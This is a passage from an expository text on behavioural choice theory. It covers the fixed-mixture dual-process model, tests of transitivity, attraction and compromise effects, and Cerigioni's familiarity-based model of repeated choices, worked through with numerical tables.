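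Little of the evidence meets that standard. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice shares outside the limits, but only one departed from them significantly. Of 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, 12 fell outside the limits and four did so significantly, about what one would expect if all the true probabilities lay inside. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 from each pair in three sets of gambles. One student violated the limits significantly in two of the sets, which used updated versions of Tversky's lotteries and lotteries of equal expected value. No student did so in the third set, which had gift certificates as prizes. In simulations, their test rejected the limits 77 percent of the time when the true probabilities lay outside them, so the scarcity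 of violations is not obviously due to too little data.

The fixed mixture is a random utility model, so it cannot describe anyone who fails this test. It may not describe everyone who passes either, because its own limit is much tighter. The two limits can be compared using a curve that Ranyard and colleagues fit to each participant, in which the chance of choosing the larger prize depends only on how many steps apart the lotteries are. For participant 3, the curve gives 88 percent for neighbours, 72 percent two steps apart, 49 percent three steps apart and 26 percent between a and e. The second column below is calculated from those curves. The last column is the p-value that Regenwetter and colleagues report, and a small value is evidence against every random utility model.

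| Tversky's participant | Smallest majority in the strongest fitted cycle | p-value for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The curves for participants 7 and 8 contain no cycle. Of the other six, only participant 2 is below 0.547. The evidence against the model is strong for participants 3 and 6, but weaker for 1, 4 and 5, because a share based on 20 choices has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The curves also come from a theory that predicts cycles, so they may exaggerate the cycles.

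Ranyard and colleagues apply the same analysis to four replications. Together with Tversky's experiment, these include 116 participants, 90 of whom have usable data. For 41 of the 90, the model with the most support produces cycles, and for 26 of those 41 the cycles are too strong for any random utility model. Their statistics and conclusion differ from those of Regenwetter and colleagues because they compare specific theories of cycles with the random-rankings account, instead of asking only whether the data rule that account out. Two of the five experiments selected participants who seemed likely to cycle.

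A person's α, ranking or weights might drift over five weeks. Masatlioglu and Vu allow for this in an extension where the same person follows different fixed mixtures at different times or in different moods, and such a person could produce cycles close to two thirds. But the extension can approximate every random utility model, so it loses the unique ranking and α that made the original worth estimating. It also would not explain the choices of the 26 people, because a mixture of random utility models is still a random utility model.

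### Separating noise from intransitive preferences

Some researchers doubt that choice frequencies can show whether people's preferences are intransitive. *Risky decision making* tests whether people cycle because they edit out small differences. It judges the earlier evidence indecisive because a mix of transitive preferences, with or without response errors, could also explain it. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) shows more generally that a large class of intransitive models predicts the same choice behaviour as transitive random choice, and concludes that telling them apart requires another kind of data.

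Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to distinguish nontransitive preferences from noise. People decide more slowly and make more errors when they are nearly indifferent, so slow choices are more likely to be mistakes. They infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, she has chosen x within that limit at least as often as y. They need no assumption about how the noise is distributed. If the preferences inferred among three options form a cycle, noise around a transitive preference cannot explain it.

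Two participants in an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues show how the method works. Both chose between lotteries like Tversky's, with prizes from $400 to $500.

| Participant | Majorities around the cycle | Verdict from response times |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 55%, 80%, 60% | Inconclusive: one of the three preferences is not confirmed |
| 27 | 65%, 90%, 60% | Genuine cycle |

The choice shares alone separate these two people. Participant 27's majorities add up to 215 percent, more than any random utility model allows, while participant 26's add up to 195 percent. Her smallest majority, 55 percent, is almost exactly the highest the fixed mixture can produce.

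Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect truly intransitive preferences. They also counted how many violations involved only fast choices, calling a pair "fast" if the participant's average time for it was below her median across all pairs. In a dataset by Davis-Stober and colleagues, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on an average of 20 out of 95 possible cycles, and in 54 percent of these all the choices were fast. In Kalenscher's data, participants violated it on an average of 47 out of 306 cycles, and the average share with only fast choices was 90 percent. If noise caused the cycles, more of them should include a slow choice.

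These results are a particular problem for the fixed mixture if intuition is faster than deliberation, as is usually assumed. In any cycle the model produces, intuition favours y over x, so the person's quickest choices from that pair should mostly be y. The choices that give x its majority should come later, when she has deliberated. The response-time method would not confirm a preference for x, because y is ahead at short time limits. A cycle that passes the test therefore looks unlike one that a fast and a slow system would produce together.

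The same reasoning shows a weakness in using the method to test dual-process models in general. The method treats slow choices as probable errors, but when the chance of deliberating is fixed, the slow choices are the ones the person gets right.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, also found evidence for cycles. They used sets of three lotteries in which the first usually pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For some sets, cycles were the most common pattern of choice. Birnbaum has argued that changing preferences and response errors together could account for their data. A similar question arises when people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) collects 323 experiments that compare choices with valuations and finds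 80 to 90 percent of them consistent with stable preferences plus noise. This is a reason to test whether noise can explain any apparent inconsistency before accepting it, though it is not evidence about cycles.

### Red buses, blue buses and inferior copies

The model does better on substitution. In Debreu's bus example, a traveller chooses a train and a red bus equally often. When an otherwise identical blue bus becomes available, the Luce rule cuts the train's share from one half to one third, although it should stay at one half if the traveller does not care about colour.

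Masatlioglu and Vu adjust the fixed mixture slightly, since the traveller is indifferent between the buses and the original model has no ties. She ranks the train first and the buses equal, and the deliberate system picks at random among options that tie for best. Both buses have the same weight, and the train weighs (1 − 2α) times as much, which makes every pairwise choice an even split. When all three are available, the train's share is

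1/(3 − 2α).

When α is between 0 and 1/2, the train's choice probability lies between one third and one half. The train gains relative to each bus because the new bus takes probability only from the intuitive part of the choice, so the train keeps the probability α it gets from deliberation.

If the traveller instead ranks the two buses equal first and the train last, each bus must have (1 − 2α) times the train's weight to produce the same pairwise splits. The train's share on the full menu is then (1 − α)/(3 − 4α), which also runs from one third to one half. For α = 1/4, it is 37.5 percent under this ranking and 40 percent when she prefers the train.

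However, the train's share reaches one half only in the limit where α approaches 1/2 and one system always chooses the train while the other always chooses a bus. It also keeps falling as more buses are added. The calculation below uses the first ranking, in which the train is best.

| Number of identical buses | Train's share, Luce rule | Train's share, α = 1/4 | Share if colour does not matter |
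|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 29% | 50% |

The intuitive system still treats ten buses as ten separate options, so the fixed mixture reduces the problem without solving it.

The train's share never falls below α, though, and Masatlioglu and Vu present this as a strength. Suppose a market contains one superior product and sellers keep adding copies of an inferior one. According to a result by Bajari and Benkard, almost all popular models of demand predict that every product's share goes to zero as the number of products grows. In the fixed mixture, the best product's share approaches α instead, because the people who deliberate choose it no matter how many copies of the inferior one there are.

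Only the leader is protected in this way. The second-best product's share goes to zero, as the copies' shares do, and the leader loses its α at once if a slightly better rival displaces it. For several products to last in a market, customers would have to rank them differently.

### How well the model fits data

Masatlioglu and Vu estimate the model on five datasets and compare it with four standard models. *Logit* is another name for the Luce rule. *Independent probit* is similar but gives each option a normally distributed error. *Nested logit* lets options in the same group be closer substitutes, and *covariance probit* lets the errors differ in size across options and be correlated. They compare the models by adjusted R², which measures how much of the variation in choice shares a model accounts for, with a deduction for each parameter.

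The main example is an experiment by Roelofsma and Read, in which 88 people chose between payments in Dutch guilders: 7 after one week, 8 after two weeks, 9 after four weeks or 10 after seven weeks. Each person chose once from each of the six possible pairs. The table gives the share who chose the earlier payment in each pair.

| Pair (guilders) | Observed | Logit | Covariance probit | Fixed mixture |
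|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 7 or 9 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 7 or 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 8 or 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted R² | | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Free parameters | | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Logit fails because the data violate moderate stochastic transitivity. People chose 7 guilders over 8 68 percent of the time and 8 over 9 83 percent of the time, but 7 over 9 only 59 percent of the time. The fixed mixture can produce this pattern. Its estimated chance of deliberating, α, is 0.625, and 7 guilders has almost no intuitive weight, so the model predicts that people choose it only when they deliberate, about 63 percent of the time against any alternative.

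The lead over covariance probit in adjusted R² comes from the deduction for parameters. Covariance probit has more parameters than there are pairs, which makes it easy to beat on this measure. Both models' predicted shares have a root mean square error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for logit. The sampling error of a share from 88 people is about 5 points, so the data cannot separate these two models. Masatlioglu and Vu also include the order-dependent Luce model, a Luce rule in which weights depend on the order in which people look at the options. They take its adjusted R² of 0.81 from its author's paper, but its predicted shares have the smallest error of all, slightly less than 4 points.

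The model uses four parameters to fit only six choice shares, and the ranking is not one of those parameters. Masatlioglu and Vu fix it in advance as earliest payment first, which agrees with ordinary models of impatience. This is also the most common pattern in the same 88 people's answers, so the ranking is based partly on the data being fitted. The method for recovering a ranking from changes in the odds needs menus of three, and this experiment has only pairs. The fit can therefore show that earliest-first is compatible with the data, but it cannot identify the ranking.

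The data are also pooled, which makes α hard to interpret. If α were the share of people who always follow the ranking, at least 62.5 percent would have chosen the earlier payment in all six pairs, but only 18 percent did. If instead everyone deliberated independently on each question with probability 0.625, the fitted shares imply that about 11 percent would have chosen the earlier payment every time. That is ten people, compared with about sixteen in the experiment. The difference probably arises because people differ, and a single α averages over those differences.

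The fixed mixture has the highest adjusted R² in two of the other four datasets, ties for the highest in a third, and ties for second in the fourth.

| Data | Options | Menus | Logit | Nested logit | Covariance probit | Fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzini and Mariotti: payments over time, 102 people | 4 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lea and Ryan: mate choice in túngara frogs | 3 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
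| Caliari: risky choices, 145 people | 4 | 11 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Apesteguia and Ballester: risky choices, 87 people | 9 | 36 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Covariance probit does better by 0.03 in the last of these, but it uses 43 parameters there and the fixed mixture uses nine. The two tie at 0.10 on McFadden's pseudo R², which measures the gain in likelihood over a baseline and makes no comparable deduction. By that measure, the fixed mixture is never more than 0.01 ahead of covariance probit in the five datasets.

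The frogs give the clearest improvement among the four. But a good fit does not show deliberation, since few people would conclude that a female frog deliberates over her choice of mate with probability α.

The same data allow a better test, because the experiments by Manzini and Mariotti and by Caliari offered every menu of two, three and four options. An analyst could estimate the ranking, α and the weights from the pairs and triples alone, then predict the four shares on the full menu. The published fits use all the menus at once.

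## Why a fixed chance of deliberating cannot produce attraction or compromise effects, and what the extensions cost

The fixed mixture can produce weak cycles because its two systems may disagree. But no combination of α, ranking and weights can produce attraction or compromise effects in their strong form, where adding an option to the menu increases another option's choice share.

### Every option loses share to a newcomer

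The Luce rule and choice by a strict preference both obey regularity. Adding option z to a menu lowers the intuitive chance of choosing any option x already there and never raises the deliberate chance. The overall probability of x is an average of the two chances, weighted by the same α before and after z is added, so it falls too.

The argument requires only that each system satisfies regularity and that α stays the same when z is added, so it holds without the Luce rule or a strict preference. To get strong effects, a modeler must give up either regularity or the constant α. Masatlioglu and Vu give up regularity in an extension where people choose only among the options they notice, and the constant α in another where it depends on the menu.

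Some effects of the strong kind are large. Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014) recount two examples from Simonson and Tversky in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*. The share of people choosing a middle-priced camera rose from 50 to 57 percent when a top model joined the menu, and the share choosing a microwave oven rose from 43 to 60 percent when a more expensive version was added.

### Which option a decoy helps

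The fixed mixture can reproduce the relative attraction effect, in which the decoy raises the target's odds against the competitor but not its share. In the opening laptop example, adding B's decoy lowers A's share from 50 to 42 percent and B's from 50 to 48, and the decoy gets 10. The model matches these shares exactly if the person deliberates three eighths of the time, ranks B first when deliberating, and gives A, B and the decoy intuitive weights of 84, 21 and 20. On the larger menu, the intuitive system picks A in 84 cases out of 125, so A's share is 0.625 × 0.672 = 0.42.

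But B gains only because deliberation ranks it above A, so the decoy's resemblance to B plays no part. Suppose the shop replaces B's decoy with one that resembles A, a heavier laptop with A's screen. If this decoy also has an intuitive weight of 20, the shares are again 42 for A, 48 for B and 10 for the decoy. B's share still rises, whereas an attraction effect would raise A's.

This holds for any numbers. Adding the decoy d raises the best option's odds against the rival y by αw(d)/((1 − α)w(y)), which depends on the weights of d and y but not on which option d resembles.

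An experimenter can use this to test the model with two menus, one with A's decoy and one with B's. On each menu she calculates B's share among the people who chose A or B. If there is an attraction effect, B's share should be higher when B's decoy is present. In the example it is 53.3 percent on both menus, so the measured effect is zero. Each person contributes zero as long as the two decoys have equal weight for that person, so pooling people with different rankings, weights and values of α also gives zero.

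If the decoys differ in weight, the test gives a small effect in either direction. Suppose A's decoy has a weight of 10 and B's still has 20. B's share is then 51.7 percent with A's decoy and 53.3 percent with its own, which looks like an attraction effect of 1.6 points. If the two decoys swap weights, the effect is −1.6 points, which looks as though each decoy makes buyers less likely to choose the option it resembles.

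A decoy that few people choose also has little influence. The decoy's and the rival's shares are proportional to their weights, so the gain in odds also equals α/(1 − α) times the ratio of the decoy's share to the rival's. If 2 percent of customers bought the inferior laptop, B's share of sales of the two original laptops would rise from 50 to 50.6 percent.

### Why the middle option gains nothing from its position

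In a compromise effect, the middle option should gain on the cheap option when the expensive one is added, and on the expensive option when the cheap one is added. In the fixed mixture, only the option that deliberation ranks first gains on both of the others, so the middle option does so only if the person already prefers it.

Even then its position has nothing to do with the gain. Suppose a shop sells four cameras, a, b, c and d, in order of price. Camera b is in the middle of {a, b, c} and at the cheap end of {b, c, d}. A compromise effect would make the odds of b against c higher on {a, b, c}. The formula gives the following results if a and d have equal weights:

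| Deliberate ranking | Odds of b against c are higher on |
|---|---|
| b first | neither menu |
| c first | neither menu |
| a, b, c, d | {b, c, d} |
| d, c, b, a | {b, c, d} |

The last two rows show the reverse of a compromise effect. Someone who always prefers the cheaper camera gives the deliberate bonus to a on {a, b, c} and to b on {b, c, d}, so b does better as the extreme option than as the middle one. A compromise effect requires a ranking that puts some camera below both the next cheaper and the next more expensive one, as the ranking a, c, b, d does with b. Few buyers who care about price and quality would have such a ranking.

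### When people overlook options

In the first extension, a person chooses from the options she notices, or from those in stock. Masatlioglu and Vu adapt Brady and Rehbeck's method. Each set of options T has a probability π(T) of being the set she notices. On menu S she can notice only subsets of S, so her probability of noticing T is π(T) divided by the sum of π over all subsets of S. She then chooses from T according to the fixed mixture. If T is empty, she chooses nothing.

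Here is a case, with invented numbers, in which a decoy d raises the share of its target x against a competitor y.

| Options noticed | none | x | y | x, y | d | x, d | y, d | x, y, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 3 | 36 | 6 | 15 |

Perhaps x and d stand side by side on a shelf, and customers often miss y when they see that shelf. The person ranks y first, x second and d last, and the intuitive weights are 2 for x, 2 for y and 1 for d. Without the decoy d, only the first four columns are possible. Their probabilities add up to 40 percent, and dividing each by that total means she notices nothing 10 percent of the time, x alone 10 percent, y alone 30 percent and both 50 percent.

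| Chance of deliberating | x from {x, y} | x from {x, y, d} | y from {x, y} | y from {x, y, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 30% | 43.2% | 60% | 36.2% |
| α = 0 | 35% | 44% | 55% | 32% |
| α = 1 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 53% |

With α at 0.2, the decoy raises x's share from 30 to 43.2 percent, which is a strong attraction effect. The effect remains when α is 0 and the person always chooses by weight, and it is largest when α is 1 and she always follows her ranking. The extension's attraction effect therefore comes from what people notice and does not require pairing two systems.

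The share of customers who buy nothing falls from 10 to 4 percent, which accounts for part of x's gain. But x's share of purchases also rises, from 38.9 to 45.8 percent when α is 0.

The attraction effect also depends on which options a person notices together. Suppose she notices each option independently of the others. If she misses the decoy, she chooses as she would have without it. If she notices it, it joins the set she chooses from, and the fixed mixture then lowers x's probability. Either way, the decoy cannot raise x's probability. To produce attraction, a modeler must therefore assume that adding the decoy makes people more likely to notice x or less likely to notice y, which is close to assuming the effect.

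#### What this extension costs

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that an analyst can still recover everything uniquely, including the noticing probabilities. The key is the share of people who leave with nothing. In the example, this share is 50 percent when the shop offers only x, 57.1 percent when it offers only d, and 8.5 percent when it offers both. The reciprocals of these shares are 2, 1.75 and 11.75. The first two both count the customers who notice nothing, so subtracting them from the third requires adding 1 back, which gives 9. People therefore notice exactly x and d nine times as often as they notice nothing, matching the table (36 against 4). Similar arithmetic removes the effect of overlooked options from all the choice probabilities, and the corrected probabilities must satisfy the five axioms of the fixed mixture.

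The extension needs more data than the basic model. With ten options, the basic model has a ranking and ten free numbers, namely α and nine weight ratios. The extension adds 1,023 noticing probabilities, and an analyst who wants to recover them all must observe choices from every possible menu. The analyst must also observe people choosing nothing, so the method does not work in experiments that force everyone to pick something. The extension assumes that anyone who chooses nothing noticed nothing, which is wrong for a customer who looked at every laptop and disliked them all.

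Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, reach a similar conclusion about the source of such effects using a model without a deliberate system of this kind. Their decision-maker shortlists options from the menu and then chooses among them by the Luce rule. Suppose she shortlists both x and y from the pair, with weights of 1 and 9, so that she chooses x 10 percent of the time. If adding d to the menu leads her to shortlist only x and d, each with a weight of 1, she chooses x half the time, which violates regularity. Caliari and Petri prove that regularity holds for every set of weights only if the shortlist always consists of the options tied for the top of a single ranking.

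She drops y even though it has nine times the weight of x, which may seem odd. Caliari and Petri therefore also study people who never drop an option that outweighs one they keep. Regularity can still fail for these people. Someone who shortlists both x and y from the pair, but only x once d is added, will choose x every time from the larger menu, whatever the weights.

### A chance of deliberating that depends on the menu

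The other way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to let α change when the decoy is added. Masatlioglu and Vu find this natural, because it takes more effort to compare options carefully when there are many or when they are very similar.

The formula can also be derived from an assumption about effort, and the derivation shows what we assume when we hold α constant. The intuitive system chooses probabilities that minimise total effort, to which each option x contributes p(x)²/w(x). More salient options take less effort to pick, and each further pick of the same option takes more effort than the last. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot reduce total effort, so p(x)/w(x) must be equal for all options, which is the Luce rule.

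The deliberate system then adds a requirement. The probability of the best option must exceed its Luce share by at least an amount m, which may differ between menus. The cheapest way to meet this requirement is to raise the best option's probability by exactly m and to share out the rest among the other options in proportion to their weights. The result is the fixed-mixture formula for that menu, with

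α = m / (1 − w(best)/W).

The denominator is the share of intuitive choices that miss the best option, so α is the fraction of these misses that deliberation corrects. With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the ranking x, y, z, intuition misses x half the time when all three options are available. If deliberation raises the probability of choosing x by 0.1, it corrects a fifth of these misses. Then α is 0.2, and the choice probabilities are again 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16.

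For α to be constant, m must be proportional to the misses on every menu. The table compares this case with two other requirements a person might have. She might require the same improvement of 0.08 on every menu, or she might require that she choose the best option at least 65 percent of the time.

| Menu | Intuitive share of the best option | m that gives α = 0.2 | α if m is always 0.08 | α if the best option must reach 65% |
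|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| {x, y} | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| {x, z} | 0.714 | 0.057 | 0.28 | 0 |
| {y, z} | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

On the interventionist account, a person deliberates when her intuitive answer is not good enough. The most natural reading of "good enough" is a minimum standard, as in the last column, where α varies from 0 to 0.30. A constant α requires her to correct the same fraction of her mistakes on every menu, which is a demanding assumption about someone trying to save effort. The modelers also chose the squared cost, which builds in the Luce rule.

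Once α can vary, the model can easily produce strong attraction. Suppose a person ranks x above y and y above d, and the weights of x, y and d are 3, 5 and 2. With α at 0.2, she chooses x from {x, y} half the time. If adding the decoy d raises α to 0.5, she chooses x from the full menu 65 percent of the time.

But the same decoy could equally help y by lowering α. The model passes the two-decoy test only if people deliberate more often when the decoy resembles x than when an equally salient decoy resembles y. Nothing in the model accounts for this difference. Masatlioglu and Vu's reason for letting α vary does not account for it either, because both decoys make the menu larger and its options more alike.

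### A model that fits almost anything

Masatlioglu and Vu show that, with three options, a mixture with a menu-dependent α can fit any set of positive choice probabilities that violates IIA, so observing such probabilities cannot refute the model.

Counting parameters makes the result less surprising. The three pairs and the full menu give five independent shares, while the model has six continuous parameters (an α for each of the four menus and two weight ratios) and a choice of ranking. The only restriction left is that adding the best option must lower the odds of the middle option against the worst. The analyst can satisfy it whenever IIA fails, because the odds between some two options then change when the third is added. The analyst can call the added option the best and the option whose odds fell the middle one.

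The model can fit any set of positive choice shares on three options except those that follow the Luce rule, and it excludes those only because every α must be greater than 0. If α could be 0, no choices by such a person could count against the model.

With four or more options, the model makes a testable prediction. The odds of choosing one option over another must be the same on every menu where neither is the best. Testing this requires at least two such menus, and three options provide only one.

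The analyst also loses the ranking. Masatlioglu and Vu's example is a steep cycle in which a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x 75 percent of the time each, and picks each option a third of the time when all three are available. The cycle is too steep for any random utility model, including the fixed mixture. The menu-dependent version fits the choices exactly in at least three ways:

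| Ranking, best first | Weights of x, y, z | α on {x, y} | α on {y, z} | α on {x, z} | α on {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1, 4, 4 | 11/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| y, z, x | 4, 1, 4 | 1/16 | 11/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| z, x, y | 4, 4, 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 11/16 | 1/4 |

Each option is best in one row and worst in another, so the three rankings disagree about every pair. According to the top row, the person deliberates in 69 percent of her choices between x and y but in only 6 percent of her choices between x and z. The other rows account for the same behaviour just as exactly, but in quite different ways. An analyst using the model to advise her could recommend any of the three options.

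### What agreement between the systems restores

Masatlioglu and Vu recover the ranking by assuming that the two systems order the options in the same way. If x ranks above y, it also has a larger weight, so it is more popular than y on every menu that contains both, whatever the value of α. The analyst can therefore infer the ranking from the options' popularity on any menu. The data still fit a range of values for α and for the weight of the best option, because deliberation adds to that option's probability on every menu where it appears.

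The assumption that the two systems agree rules out much of what the extension was supposed to explain. Since popularity must follow one ranking, there can be no choice cycles, and a decoy cannot make the less popular of two options overtake the more popular one. An option that already leads can still gain share. With weights of 5, 4 and 1 for x, y and d, for example, x rises from 60 to 65 percent if α goes from 0.1 on the pair to 0.3 on the full menu. But in the microwave experiment the target overtook its competitor, rising from 43 to 60 percent while the competitor fell from 57 to 27. Echenique and colleagues, following Rieskamp and colleagues, also define the compromise effect as an overtaking, in which a middle option is no more popular than its neighbour in the pair but becomes more popular when the other extreme is added. The model cannot produce this effect either.

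Agreement also excludes the most interesting people in the basic model, those whose favourite option is not the one that catches the eye.

Masatlioglu and Vu offer another way to infer preferences when the systems disagree. If the analyst knows from outside the data which option is best, but not how the others rank, she can rank any two others by checking which of them is chosen less often when the best one is added. Their example is an economist choosing where to publish, who may be unsure how two good macroeconomics journals compare but knows that *Econometrica* is better than both. In the cycle above, knowing the best option would pick out one row of the table. But this works only where people agree on what is best, and in those cases an analyst has less need of a model to discover preferences.

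### A population of people who sometimes deliberate

One way to try to produce context effects is to keep α constant for each person but let people differ. Masatlioglu and Vu's extension for a person who changes over time also covers this case, giving each group its own α, ranking and weights. As with one person, the extension can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired.

A population can approximate a random utility model if it has one group for each of the model's rankings, in the same proportions. Each group's weights fall steeply down its ranking, such as 10,000, 100 and 1, so its intuitive system picks the best available option about 99 percent of the time. Its deliberate system always picks that option. Steeper weights bring the population closer to the model, but it can never match certain models exactly, because a new option always takes some share from every existing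 one. In the bus example, the train can keep 39.9 percent as more buses arrive, but not exactly 40 percent.

This flexibility does not extend to strong attraction, because each person obeys regularity and so the population does too. The approximation works for any α, however small. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that a population of people who follow only the Luce rule can approximate exactly the same set of models, so the flexibility does not come from deliberation.

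### Context effects from one system

Several economists have extended the Luce rule without adding a deliberate system. Comparing dual-process models with three of these extensions shows which context effects don't require a second system.

In the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, a person first uses a Luce rule to pick an attribute that at least one option on the menu has, then uses another Luce rule to pick among the options that have it. This solves the problem of duplicates. If "bus" has a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2, she takes the train 40 percent of the time however many identical buses there are.

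The attribute rule can also produce a stronger cycle than the fixed mixture. Gul and colleagues describe three options and three equally important attributes. Option r has the first attribute strongly (4) and the third weakly (1), s has the second strongly and the first weakly, and t has the third strongly and the second weakly. In a choice between r and s, r wins 4 times in 5 if the chooser picks the first attribute, always if the chooser picks the third, and never if the chooser picks the second, so r wins 60 percent of the time. Likewise, s beats t and t beats r 60 percent of the time. But Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, so it obeys regularity, and adding an option cannot raise a target's share.

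The perception-adjusted Luce model of Echenique and colleagues can produce attraction and compromise effects. A person considers the options one after another, in an order that may reflect familiarity or salience. She chooses the current option with its Luce probability and otherwise moves to the next. If she rejects them all, she chooses nothing. Suppose she considers x, then y, then a decoy z, with weights of 6, 3 and 1.

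| Menu | Takes x | Reaches y | Takes y on reaching it | Share of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| {x, y, z} | 60% | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The decoy makes the chooser more likely to consider y, but less likely to choose it when she does. Echenique and colleagues prove that y's share rises whenever the weight of x is large enough. The model can also produce a compromise effect if she considers the cheapest option first and the most expensive last. Suppose the weights are 5 for the cheap option, 8 for the middle one and 4 for the expensive one. When only the cheap and middle options are available, she chooses the middle one 37.9 percent of the time and the cheap one 38.5 percent. When all three are available, she chooses the middle one 33.2 percent of the time and the cheap one 29.4 percent.

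In this model, a decoy never raises the share of the option that a person considers first, so it can lift only one of two rivals. This fits evidence cited by Echenique and colleagues that experimenters find attraction more often when the decoy favours the higher-quality option. Under the formula for the simple version above, y can gain at most about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the microwave's 17. For larger effects, a modeler has to give leaving with nothing its own weight, which in the full model can differ between menus and even be negative. This gives the modeler freedom similar to that of a menu-dependent α.

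The focal Luce model of Kovach and Tserenjigmid, which Masatlioglu and Vu discuss, increases the weight of options that stand out on a menu. If x and y have weights of 3 and 5, x is chosen from the pair 37.5 percent of the time. If adding a decoy with a weight of 1 makes x stand out and doubles x's weight to 6, x is chosen from the larger menu 50 percent of the time.

If both options in a pair stand out equally, choices from three options and their pairs are enough to distinguish the focal model from the fixed mixture. Suppose one option's odds against each of the others rise when the remaining option joins the menu. In the focal model, that option is the one that stands out, and adding it leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. In the fixed mixture, it is the option that deliberation ranks first, and adding it must shift the odds between the other two toward the one that deliberation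 ranks lower.

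## Repeating a past choice when the situation is familiar

In *Dual Decision Processes* (Cerigioni, 2021), whether a person deliberates depends on her history, and not on chance as in the fixed mixture. The first time a shopper faces a supermarket shelf, she works out which products suit her best. If the shelf looks much the same a week later, she takes the same products, and she works it out again only when the prices or the products have visibly changed.

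In the model, each choice takes place in an *environment*, which can be the menu, the attributes of the options, or something irrelevant like the way a shop displays them. A similarity function gives every pair of environments a number between 0 and 1, and each person has a similarity threshold, θ. If the present environment's similarity to an earlier one is above θ, and the option she chose then is available now, the intuitive system chooses it again. Otherwise the deliberate system picks the option that ranks highest in a strict preference. A person with a low θ finds many situations familiar and rarely deliberates, which Cerigioni interprets as a sign that thinking takes her a lot of effort. If she could repeat several different past choices, the model does not determine which one she repeats.

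### Eight menus

The working-paper version, Cerigioni (2019), illustrates the model with options numbered 1 to 10. The person prefers lower numbers and has a θ of 0.55. The environment is the menu, and the similarity of two menus is the number of options they share divided by the number of distinct options across both.

In the table, *menu familiarity* is the highest similarity to any earlier menu whose chosen option is available again. *Choice familiarity* is the highest similarity to any earlier menu from which she chose the same option as now. Each is 0 if no earlier menu qualifies.

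| | Menu | Choice | Menu familiarity | Choice familiarity | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | deliberate |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | intuitive |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | deliberate |
| 4 | 2, 4, 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | deliberate |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | deliberate |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | intuitive |
| 7 | 2, 4, 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | deliberate |
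| 8 | 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | intuitive |

Menu 2 shares four of six options with menu 1, so she takes 3 again, although 1 and 2 are now available and she prefers both. Menu 3 shares only three of seven options with menu 2, so she deliberates and takes 1. On menu 6 she could repeat either 3 (from menu 2) or 1 (from menu 3), and in Cerigioni's model she repeats 1.

She chose 3 from menu 2 only because she was repeating her choice from menu 1, which did not include 1. Menu 2 did include 1, and she later chose 1 when 3 was available. An observer who treated both choices as preferences would infer that she prefers 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, which no ranking can fit. The choice from menu 2 is her only mistake, because the options she repeats on menus 6 and 8 happen to be the best available.

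### Sorting the choices

Cerigioni's algorithm recovers the labels in the last column when the analyst knows the similarity function but neither θ nor the ranking.

The person took an option for the first time from each of menus 1, 3 and 4, so these choices cannot be repetitions and must be deliberate. Menu 3 has a familiarity of 0.43, so θ is at least 0.43. She took option 1 from menu 5, but the most similar menu from which she had taken it before has a similarity of only 0.40. This is below θ, so she deliberated again. Menu 5 has a familiarity of 0.50, so θ is at least 0.50. Menu 7 also has a familiarity of 0.50, which does not exceed θ, so that choice was deliberate too.

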